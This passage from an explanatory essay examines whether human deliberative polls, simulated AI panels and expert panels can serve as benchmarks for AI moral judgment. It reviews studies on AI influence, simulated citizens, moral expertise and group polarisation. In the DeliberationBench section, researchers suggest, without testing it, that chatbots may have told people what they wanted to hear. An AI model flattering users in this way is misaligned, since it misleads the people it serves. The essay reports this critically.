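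Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both for the America in One Room questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none really existed. The association was not significant among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the content of the conversation seems to have mattered. But the travel group was only a third as large as the other, which makes a real association harder to detect.

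Opinions became more spread out after people talked to an AI, with the standard deviation of the ratings rising by 0.11 on the America in One Room questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. This rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). In the polls, the standard deviation fell by 0.13. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do, but they did not test this.

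The six models influenced people in very similar ways, although people rated some as much better to talk to than others. This is another reason not to count six models' agreement with a panel as six independent pieces of evidence.

DeliberationBench measured the AI's effect on people, which may differ from the AI's own committed verdict. A model might help someone think clearly about a wealth tax without recommending one, or recommend one so clumsily that the person turns against it. Researchers could ask the same models to rate all 65 proposals and compare their ratings with the polls' final results. But the models came out after those polls, so there is a serious risk that their training data included the results. Developers also train their models to follow company policy on the matters covered by the chatbot questions. If a model answers that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive,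 that answer may simply reflect its training.

Hewitt and colleagues themselves advise against training models to match the polls. An AI might know something that a poll's experts left out, and in that case it would be better for the AI's influence to depart from the poll.

### Simulated panels

If real panels are so expensive, an obvious alternative is to simulate one with AI agents and count the votes in an afternoon.

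A simulated panel consists of AI, so checking an AI's verdict against it means comparing one AI output with another. If the same model produces both, they share almost every source of error. Their agreement would then be evidence only if the simulated panel reliably reached the conclusions that real people would have reached. Three recent studies suggest that it does not.

#### The Shin-Kori reactors

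In a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compares the real results with simulations by six models. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents, each with the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of one actual respondent. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

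| | At first | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting, while the real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming. A government relying on any of these simulations would have received the opposite recommendation to the real panel's.

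These figures make the real panel look as if it barely moved because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to about 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to about 39%. Roughly a third of the panel made up their minds, and they split in nearly the same proportions as the people who already had. Someone comparing an AI's verdict with this panel could therefore call the panel's conclusion stable if they left out the undecided, or say it changed a great deal if they counted them.

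Contamination should have brought the simulations' results closer to the real panel's, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. All six models correctly identified the real panel's recommendation to resume when the researchers asked directly, so a model can evidently recall a panel's decision without reproducing it. When the researchers reran the experiment with a fictional plant name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved 7 to 26 points further away, so the real name may have been bringing those three closer to it.

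In one variant, the researchers told each agent which side its respondent had chosen in the first survey. Five of the six panels then ended with a majority for resuming, but mostly because the agents kept the side they had been given. Among agents whose answer after reading the summaries conflicted with that side, at least 88% still ended on it, so this variant was closer to copying the first survey than to simulating a discussion.

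The agents also gave little weight to one another's arguments. The researchers showed agents an argument against their position and varied only its label. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous statement, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. With no label, about 75% switched. People on a real panel are supposed to learn from one another, so this result casts doubt on any simulation of one.

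The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Real members had three days of presentations, questions and moderated discussion, while the agents had two summaries and three short turns each. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning. But even before discussion began, support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and five of the six models differed significantly from the real panel.

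#### Views of the other party

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room to test whether AI agents change their minds as people do. They gave models the profiles of its 526 participants and had them answer survey questions before and after reading a balanced briefing. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as all 526 participants. The other four models answered 20 questions, and three of them answered as only 100 participants each.

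The most striking results came from five statements about supporters of the other party, such as "They are not thinking clearly." On average, people's agreement fell by 0.21 points on the 0 to 10 scale over the weekend. Agreement among GPT-5.1's agents rose by 0.50 after the briefing, so they seemed to become more hostile, unlike people. Gemini 2.0 Flash (−1.36), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−1.04) and Llama 3.3 70B (−1.42) moved in the same direction as people but five to seven times as far. DeepSeek V3 hardly moved (+0.02).

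These averages combine four hostile statements with a generous one, that the other side "have good reasons", though there are better ones against them. Agreeing more with the generous statement is a sign of less hostility. Wali and Tayyab point this out, but still average it as if it were hostile. The last row below reverses the scoring of that statement before averaging.

| Change in agreement | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
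|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Average as published | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with "good reasons" reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

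With this correction, people's hostility fell about three times as much as the published figure suggests, and Gemini's overshoot shrinks from more than sixfold to about twofold. GPT-5.1 still moved the wrong way, and by a wider margin. The overshoot of Claude and Llama is probably exaggerated too, but it can't be corrected this way because the item-by-item figures cover only Gemini and GPT-5.1.

Another mismatch is that, between the two surveys, the people spent a weekend talking to one another and questioning experts, while the models in the main test only read a briefing. Wali and Tayyab list this among their limitations. If information alone has little effect on people, as Fishkin and colleagues report, then people who had only read the briefing might have moved by close to zero. DeepSeek's tiny average shift, which Wali and Tayyab count as a failure, might then have been the most humanlike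 of the five models' shifts. But its individual answers did not change the way people's did. About 97% of them stayed the same, whereas people's answers moved by 2.09 points on average, in both directions.

Some of the findings do not depend on a human comparison. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta and the rules of chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both shifted by −0.75 on the same five statements, though the articles gave no reason to think better of Republicans. If an irrelevant text can move the agents' answers this much, a shift after a relevant briefing is poor evidence that they weighed its arguments.

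Wali and Tayyab also had the agents read other participants' responses, which is closer to what happened in Dallas. This reduced GPT-5.1's shift to +0.17, still in the wrong direction, and made Gemini overshoot far more than before. They ran these models with little or no extended reasoning, and developers have since released newer ones, so these particular errors may not last. But the Shin-Kori study used several 2026 models and found similarly serious errors.

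#### Less variety than a real panel

Simulated panels also tend to lack the variety that gives a real panel much of its value. In a Korean survey that *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used for comparison, two people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of answers 4% to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol agents with matching profiles did so 46% to 47% of the time. Adding more agents of this kind therefore brings few new points of view to a panel.

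Flechtner found something similar in 1,320 simulated discussions on the topics of 12 real citizens' assemblies. The AI groups started with about a third of the diversity of the human ones, measured by how far apart members' survey answers were. During deliberation, the human groups' answers moved closer together, while the AI groups' answers drifted slightly apart. These differences were not visible in the transcripts. On a standard measure of how respectful and well justified a discussion is, the AI groups scored 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for a human deliberative poll.

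The AI groups did worst on a moral question, the kind this test would most need them to handle well. When Flechtner instructed them in the norms of good deliberation, their Deliberative Reason Index rose by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people. The largest gain was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden, where the dispute is largely about what people owe to strangers.

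Giving the agents more varied profiles did not solve the problem. In a small pilot, profiles based on real assembly members' views made the groups more diverse than human ones, but the index did not improve. A simulated panel can resemble a cross-section of the public and still not reason as a human panel would.

Simulated panels therefore cannot replace human ones in this test. Better models might change that, but organisers could find out only by comparing simulated panels with real ones on the same questions, so they would still need human participants. The Shin-Kori researchers suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments and perspectives. An unaided panel's briefing cannot include arguments from these debates, because they would be AI input. Organisers could safely use a simulation to rehearse their timetable or find confusing questions.

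### Policy questions and moral ones

Most of this evidence concerns policy. Whether to finish two reactors or tax the rich is partly a moral question, but the answer also depends on what the policy would do. Someone may oppose a wealth tax because it takes what people have earned, or because they expect the rich to move abroad. If they change their mind over a weekend, a new moral consideration may have persuaded them, or they may have learned that fewer rich people leave than they had thought. Hewitt and colleagues note that participants in deliberative polls learn facts, so this learning could explain a fair amount of the change in their views.

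This limits what agreement on such questions could show. An AI that matched the final results of America in One Room might have good moral judgment, or it might just know a lot about tax and immigration. The Irish and French assemblies dealt with more clearly moral questions, but two famous verdicts, one from each, are far too few to test an AI, even without the contamination.

A deliberative poll on new moral cases would avoid much of this difficulty, because the write-up of a case can settle some of the facts. The write-up of the pain-transfer case, for example, states how long the pain lasts and whether it does any harm. If support for a fee fell from 55 of 100 members on Friday to 40 on Sunday, members can't have switched because they learned that the procedure was more dangerous than they thought. Organisers would still have to ask what members assumed about matters the write-up left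 open, such as how many volunteers would be poor, and whether the members who switched had changed those assumptions.

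## Expert panels as the comparison

An expert panel can judge dozens of cases in the time a citizens' assembly spends on one. This speed only helps if the experts judge well, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can be an expert on right and wrong.

### The case for moral expertise

In a three-page article, *Moral experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that people can have moral expertise. He was answering philosophers such as C. D. Broad, who thought it was not their job to tell people what to do. As Singer (2024) recalls, Broad held that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong, and he left moral exhortation to clergymen, politicians and newspapers.

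Singer's argument does not depend on special information. Someone deciding whether to eat meat has the difficult task of gathering facts, working out which ones matter, combining them with a basic moral position and allowing for the bias that comes from enjoying meat. In the version reprinted in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, Singer concludes that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has ample time to gather information and think, will probably reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks these advantages.

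A citizens' panel already gives its members information and time, so by Singer's argument, experts mainly add familiarity with moral concepts and arguments.

In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), David Archard doubts that philosophers have moral expertise, on the grounds that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already understand and live by. A philosopher whose theory permitted torturing children for amusement would give up the theory and keep the common-sense verdict. Archard rejects four common objections to moral expertise: that moral philosophers disagree wildly with one another, that nobody has a clear way to identify moral experts, that morality is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people do not follow experts' advice.

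Moral judgment also brings little feedback. Chess players learn of their mistakes by losing games, but an ethicist who misjudges a case may never find out. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, argue that moral expertise is unlikely to develop to a high standard without accurate feedback. Critics are quick to point out a philosopher's bad inferences, but they are unlikely to correct starting assumptions that they share.

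Even if moral experts exist, panel organisers have to find them. Sarah McGrath, a Princeton philosopher and a guest on the Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *Are there moral experts?*, holds that moral expertise is no more mysterious in principle than other kinds, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify. To pick the people with the best moral judgment, organisers would already need to know which judgments are best. In practice they pick by credentials, such as a doctorate or years on a hospital committee. Philosophers mostly trust those credentials. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, in which the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought philosophical training helped people acquire it, though philosophers have an interest in saying so.

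### Philosophers and the order of cases

Researchers can test whether irrelevant details sway philosophers' moral judgments, even though they cannot check directly whether those judgments are right. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of well-known cases in different orders. One pair was a version of the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, in which a bystander either switches a runaway boxcar towards one person or pushes someone into its path. Philosophers gave the two acts the same rating 54% of the time when they saw the switch first and 73% when they saw the push first. Among people outside universities, the figures were 53% and 68%.

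Participants then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed the doctrine when the order of two pairs of cases encouraged them to treat the cases in each pair differently, compared with 28% when the order encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Schwitzgebel, in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), suggests that in cases like these philosophers are more skilled at finding principles to justify their verdicts than at applying stable principles to reach them.

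For a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the same researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). On average, they rated switching the boxcar 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, so the order moved the average rating from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers shifted about as much as the other academics. The researchers told half of the participants to consider other versions of the case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Those participants took about twice as long, but the order effect did not shrink.

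Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when cases of this type described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the cases described how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

Ethics specialists were no less affected by the order of the cases than other philosophers. They gave both boxcar cases the same rating 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% for the other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 of them. The larger study did not replicate the 2012 finding that order also changes which principles philosophers endorse. In it, 59% endorsed double effect after seeing the switch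 case first and 62% after seeing it second. The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five cases, the framing swayed both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Philosophers seemed to do better on one case, in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople answered differently depending on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant difference. Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

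These experiments mostly measure first reactions. When no delay was enforced, the typical participant in the larger boxcar study spent under a minute on a case, working alone and hearing no objections. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the usual methods of ethics against such results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were unusually good at evaluating arguments. Experts may therefore add more to a panel that debates its cases than to one whose members answer separately.

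Organisers can easily reduce order effects by giving each expert the cases in a different random order. The AI should answer each case in a new conversation, so that earlier cases cannot influence its answers.

### Five physicians and three models

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu et al., 2025), the comparison of physicians and AI models mentioned earlier, used 44 hypothetical yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, the principle that patients should make their own decisions about treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a previous heart attack refuses help from the ambulance crew his wife has called. He is in distress but knows who and where he is. Should the crew take him to hospital anyway?

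Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5) answered the cases. Neither the physicians nor the models were given the others' answers or the source of the cases. Mugu and colleagues treated the physicians' majority answer as the panel's conclusion.

The models agreed with one another almost as well as the physicians did (kappa 0.73 versus 0.77), but they did not agree well with the physicians until the researchers reworked the prompts.

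| Model | Cases matched at first | Kappa at first | Cases matched after rework | Kappa after rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

Gemini at first matched the physicians on exactly half of the cases. ChatGPT matched them on 27, which is not much better, since someone flipping a coin would match at least that many about 9% of the time. Agreement among all three models might have reassured a hospital that consulted them, although its own physicians would often have disagreed with all three.

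Only the first scores are an independent comparison, because Mugu and colleagues knew the physicians' answers and kept revising the prompts on the same 44 cases until the number of mismatches stopped falling. In one case, nine-year-old Rachel breaks her elbow at school and a teacher brings her to hospital. She needs surgery, but it is not an emergency. The original question was whether the surgeon could proceed, and Gemini answered yes because surgery was in Rachel's best interest. The revised question, which ChatGPT drafted at the researchers' request, was whether the surgeon had the necessary consent and authority. Gemini then answered no because Rachel was too young to consent and her guardian had to do so.

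The revised question tells the model which consideration decides the case, and the researchers kept revising the prompts and retesting them on the same cases until the scores stopped rising. The higher scores show that people who know the answer they want can steer a model towards it, which may be useful to a hospital with settled policies. To find out whether the new prompts improved the models' judgment more generally, the researchers could have revised them using half of the cases and tested them on the other half.

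Some of the disagreement behind the low first scores may also come from unclear questions and scoring rules. Gemini may have taken the original question about Rachel to be about whether surgery was medically appropriate, which is a fair reading. Mugu and colleagues also counted a missing answer from a model as "no".

The panel also falls short of what the test needs because its members were physicians, not ethicists, and its conclusion was the majority of their separate answers, with no reported discussion. Their strong agreement may partly reflect shared knowledge of rules, since law and hospital policy largely settle who can consent to a child's operation. Some of the cases came from a published textbook, *100 Cases in Clinical Ethics and Law*, so the models may have read them. If the physicians shared the book's answers, this would normally raise the models' agreement with the panel, so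 it is unlikely to explain the low scores. Developers have since replaced all three models.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, compared the considerations raised by newer models and by philosophers, but not their verdicts. They used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the points a good answer should cover. When models wrote their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the points in the philosophers' rubrics and GPT-5.4 covered 88%. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, covered 86%, so the task does little to separate good judges from poor ones. An AI also decided which points matched.

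Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the experts' work. They report that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that rubrics should be general, and that rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. So if an AI disagrees with an expert panel, the panel's answer needs checking too.

### When the AI reaches the experts first

Some studies give experts the AI's work before asking for their judgment. Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, asked six ethicists to grade GPT-4's answers to eight medical cases. The answers averaged 4.1 out of 5 across six measures, with the highest scores for technical clarity (4.7) and the lowest for depth and acceptability (both 3.8). The ethicists' grades were only loosely consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.54,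 where 1 is perfect consistency.

These ethicists read GPT-4's answer before giving their own judgment, so it could have persuaded them. The lower marks for acceptability suggest that it did not fully persuade them, but we cannot tell from a mark of 3.8 what they would have recommended. Replying to Balas and colleagues in *Large language models in medical ethics*, Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024) warn against treating such models as experts. They would rather use the models to search medical records and literature, and to help students practise ethical reflection.

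In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B write 1,248 multiple-choice questions on topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual, then answer all of them. Twelve physicians each answered about 125 of the questions. On average, the physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time. The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time.

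The physicians reached their own answers, but the models had chosen the dilemmas, the wording and the possible replies, so a physician could not propose a different reply. The models also chose subjects unevenly. About 35% of the questions on inclusiveness, one of the four categories, concerned transgender issues. The physicians were therefore not an unaided panel, even though nobody told them the models' answers.

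A model agreed with a typical physician about as often as another physician did. This is limited evidence of success, because the physicians disagreed so much that there was hardly a panel conclusion to match. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' greater consistency could make them useful consultants in ambiguous cases, but models that learned from similar writing could also be consistently wrong.

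### The same textbooks

In medical ethics, human experts and AI models share an unusually clear influence. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* made four principles central to how medical schools teach the subject: do good (beneficence), avoid harm (nonmaleficence), respect patients' choices (autonomy) and treat people fairly (justice). When Soffer and colleagues asked the models which principles guided their answers, the same four came up most often.

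If an ethicist and an AI both judge the pain-transfer case by these principles, they will probably both weigh the volunteers' consent against the unfairness of recruiting mostly poor people. They may also both overlook something the principles do not bring to mind, such as whether a society that buys relief from pain becomes less willing to comfort people who are suffering. Their agreement would then be weak evidence, as in the earlier calculation where a shared source settled many of the answers.

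But learning the same principles does not guarantee the same verdict, because someone still has to decide which principle matters most. Soffer and colleagues found questions on which all the models gave the standard answer while the physicians disagreed. One question was about teenagers who ask a doctor for advice about sexual health. All the models favoured strict confidentiality, but some physicians would have made exceptions when the patient or someone else was at risk.

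Before the panel meets, an ethicist who is not on it could write down the standard textbook answer to each case. If the AI and the panel both depart from that answer in the same direction, the textbook probably doesn't explain their agreement. Organisers could also recruit experts with different training, such as a nurse, a rabbi, a disability lawyer and a philosopher who rejects the four principles.

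### The Delphi method

On a hospital ethics committee, junior members may hesitate to contradict a senior surgeon. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts respond to one another anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone the same questions, and each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The coordinator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. The experts answer again, and either change their minds or explain why they haven't. This usually takes two to four rounds, or continues until the answers settle. The organisers may define consensus in advance, for example as 75% agreement.

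In an invented example, 15 experts consider whether to pay pain-transfer volunteers. In the first round, eight oppose a fee and seven support it. One expert then points out that a volunteer who needed money could accept one transfer after another and spend most of the year in pain. By the third round, 12 oppose the fee. Unlike most meetings, the process leaves a written record of who changed their mind, when, and why. The organisers can compare the AI's committed verdict with both the experts' separate first answers and their final ones.

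Anonymity prevents experts from deferring to a colleague's rank, but an expert who learns that most of the group disagrees may still give way without having heard a better argument. To reduce this risk, the coordinator can circulate the experts' reasons and withhold the vote count until the end.

The method also has drawbacks for this test. Experts cannot question one another directly, and the coordinator's summary can favour one side. A person has to write that summary, because the panel must deliberate without AI. A Delphi study can take weeks, during which the experts work alone at a screen, where AI use is hardest to prevent. Meeting in person would reduce that risk but would again expose the panel to the senior surgeon's influence.

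### Experts or citizens

Experts know more about their field than citizens do, which matters most when a case depends on technical facts. An intensive-care doctor may notice that a proposed treatment would prolong dying, which a citizen might miss. This advantage is smaller when the write-up settles the facts, as in the pain-transfer case. The doctor may also know less than a citizen about choosing between a week of pain and unpaid rent.

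Experts are not clearly more consistent than lay people. The five physicians in Mugu and colleagues' study agreed closely, but the 12 in Soffer and colleagues' study did not. Philosophers were about as sensitive to order and wording as other people. None of these studies compared experts with citizens who had deliberated, so they do not show which kind of panel would be more consistent.

Experts do not represent the public, so their verdicts are unsuitable as a record of considered public judgment. A moral realist looking for the right answer would not mind this if experts judged better than the public.

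Shared training counts against experts more than against citizens, who have usually read much less of the material that the AI learned from.

Using both expert and citizen panels would help show how much shared training matters. Suppose experts and citizens judge the same 20 cases and disagree on six, and the AI sides with the experts on five of those. The experts and the AI may have seen something the citizens missed, or they may have learned the same doctrine. The organisers could then present the experts' arguments, along with the best replies, to a new group of citizens. If most of this group still reject the experts' conclusions, the AI's agreement with the experts may come more from their common reading than from good judgment.

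## How group discussion can distort a panel's conclusion

Even a well-briefed panel with no AI input can reach a conclusion because its members went along with one another. This is a group effect, a change in members' judgments caused by being in a group rather than by the reasons exchanged. If an AI's verdict matches a conclusion reached this way, we learn little about the AI's judgment.

### Homogenisation, polarisation and domination

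Luskin and colleagues define three suspected distortions on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly favour).

- **Homogenisation:** members' opinions bunch together. The measure is the standard deviation of their answers before discussion minus the standard deviation afterwards.
- **Polarisation:** the group's mean moves towards the nearer end of the scale. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has polarised, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 has moderated. In everyday speech, polarisation means two camps moving apart, but here it describes a single group.
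- **Domination:** the group's mean moves towards the starting opinions of its socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income.

Here is an invented group that rates a fee for pain-transfer volunteers before and after discussion.

| Member | Degree? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | No | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Emil | No | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Farah | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| George | Yes | 1.0 | 0.9 |
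| Mean | | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Homogenisation is 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12. Polarisation is 0.1 because the mean rose by that much towards the nearer end. Domination is also 0.1 because that rise moved the group's mean towards the two graduates' starting average of 0.9.

The figures show where opinions ended up, but not why they changed. They would be the same whether George talked over Dana until she gave up or told her something true and important about the volunteers.

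Luskin and colleagues count a change as a distortion if it takes people away from the views they would hold on full consideration. Any of the three changes can happen for good reasons, without distortion. People who have hardly thought about a subject often give lukewarm answers, and thinking about it may make their views more extreme. People who have heard only one side may start out too extreme, and hearing the other may moderate them.

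Social pressure and good reasons should produce different patterns across many groups. If social pressure changes members' views, those views should become more alike, more extreme on average and closer to those of advantaged members in most groups. If members are weighing the arguments, each of these changes should occur in only about half the groups, unless people generally start with views that are much too extreme or much too moderate.

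### The case that groups go to extremes

The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) argues in *Deliberative Trouble?* that deliberating groups predictably move further in the direction they already leaned. In the original experiments, which asked about risk, 12 of 13 groups of management students made riskier decisions together than their members had made alone, and the members' private opinions became riskier too. Groups became more cautious on other questions, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. In both cases, the groups exaggerated their starting tendency.

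Panel members may shift their positions during discussion because they want to compare well with the rest of the group. Someone who thinks of herself as generous to the poor may learn that everyone else is at least as generous, and take a more generous position so that she still compares well. Members may also shift because they hear more arguments for one side. If eight of ten members already oppose a fee, the group will probably produce more arguments against it than for it, and each member will hear some new ones.

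Both explanations have some support. Sunstein cites an experiment in which people who learned one another's positions without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who talked. But he points out that this shift could be reasonable, since other people's opinions may be evidence about the right answer.

When the arguments in a discussion mostly favor one side, members are responding to reasons, so the result is not strictly a group effect. The imbalance is still a problem for the test, because an AI's training data may favor the same side.

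Sunstein later called this tendency the law of group polarisation, and in 2005 he tested it in Colorado with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They brought together about 60 people in small groups in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After discussing global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, the Boulder groups became more liberal on all three subjects and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

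The Boulder and Colorado Springs groups moved in opposite directions, so if each question has a single right answer, at least one city's groups must have moved away from it on each question. An AI that gave liberal verdicts would have agreed strongly with the Boulder groups, and a conservative one would have agreed strongly with the Colorado Springs groups.

### What happens in deliberative polls

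Luskin and colleagues looked for the three distortions in 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

| Change | Share of pairs in which it happened | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
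| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The ranges for domination cover sex, education, income and all three combined. A negative average means the opposite change was larger overall. Groups therefore became slightly more uniform, but they moderated a little more often than they polarised and moved away from their advantaged members' views about as often as towards them.

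People did change their minds, even though the averages are small. The average participant's answer moved by about 0.20 on the 0 to 1 scale, a considerable change for a few days' discussion. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other, and the advantaged generally moved slightly further.

Fishkin, a co-author, has an interest in his method doing well. But Sunstein had already accepted in 2000 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and he attributed this to the briefing materials. The two sides mostly disagree about how far results from ordinary groups apply to carefully organised ones.

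Further evidence comes from a 2010 event in which nearly 3,000 Americans met in 19 cities to discuss how to reduce the national debt. Organisers randomly assigned participants in each city to tables of about ten and gave them balanced reading materials and a trained moderator. Researchers surveyed participants before and after the discussion on six proposals, such as raising taxes on the rich and cutting defence spending.

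Random assignment made some tables more conservative than others. People at those tables tended to move in a conservative direction, whatever their own politics. Under the law of group polarisation, conservatives at conservative tables and liberals at liberal tables should have moved especially far, but neither group did. The researchers found the same pattern at a similar event on health care in California in 2007.

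Participants who found the discussion informative also tended to move against their usual politics. Liberals became more willing to cut spending, and conservatives more willing to tax the rich. That looks more like learning than loyalty to one's side, although people may call a discussion informative because it changed their minds.

These results are reassuring about extremism, but they also show that someone who happened to sit at a conservative table ended up more conservative than they would have at a liberal one. An AI's verdict on a moral question might therefore match one table's conclusion and not another's simply because of who sat where.

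### Why the results differ

Several differences between Colorado and the deliberative polls could explain the disagreement.

Mixed membership gives a group more arguments. Six liberals from Boulder may struggle to think of a good argument against affirmative action, while a random sample of the country will probably include someone who has one. Balanced briefings also supply arguments that no member would have raised. Moderators can prevent a few confident people from doing all the talking. At the 2010 event, they encouraged everyone to speak and kept their own opinions to themselves.

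The task a panel is given can also affect its conclusion. Deliberative polls don't ask participants for a joint decision or a show of hands. Someone who has supported a fee in a show of hands may find it embarrassing to oppose one an hour later. A group that has to reach a joint decision also has a reason to settle on whichever answer is ahead.

The polls differ from ordinary groups in several ways at once, so nobody can tell from this comparison which feature matters most. Luskin and colleagues call for experiments that vary the features separately. Until those are done, organisers should assume that a panel's design affects its risk of distortion. A citizens' assembly has mixed members and balanced briefings, but it votes on joint recommendations. A hospital ethics committee whose members trained together and must agree by a deadline has fewer of these protections.

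### Groups and the greater good

The three measures can miss a shift that always goes in the same moral direction. Suppose discussion makes every group 0.1 more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. A group that started at 0.3 would count as moderating, and one that started at 0.6 would count as polarising. If there were equal numbers of each kind, average polarisation could be zero even though every group had shifted in the same direction.

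*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2021) found a shift of this kind. People considered moral dilemmas and judged privately whether it was acceptable to violate a moral rule for the benefit of the greatest number. They then agreed on a judgment in small groups and judged privately again. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), includes this work and describes one face-to-face experiment and one online.

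In one study, groups' joint judgments were more utilitarian than individuals', but the discussion did not change what members thought privately. Members consented to a judgment they "did not necessarily buy into personally", according to the paper's highlights, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in the blog post *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021).

A panel's joint judgment is hard to treat as its conclusion if members' private views stay the same after discussion. In that case, there is no sign that discussion improved their judgment, and the joint judgment may only reflect what they were willing to accept without objecting.

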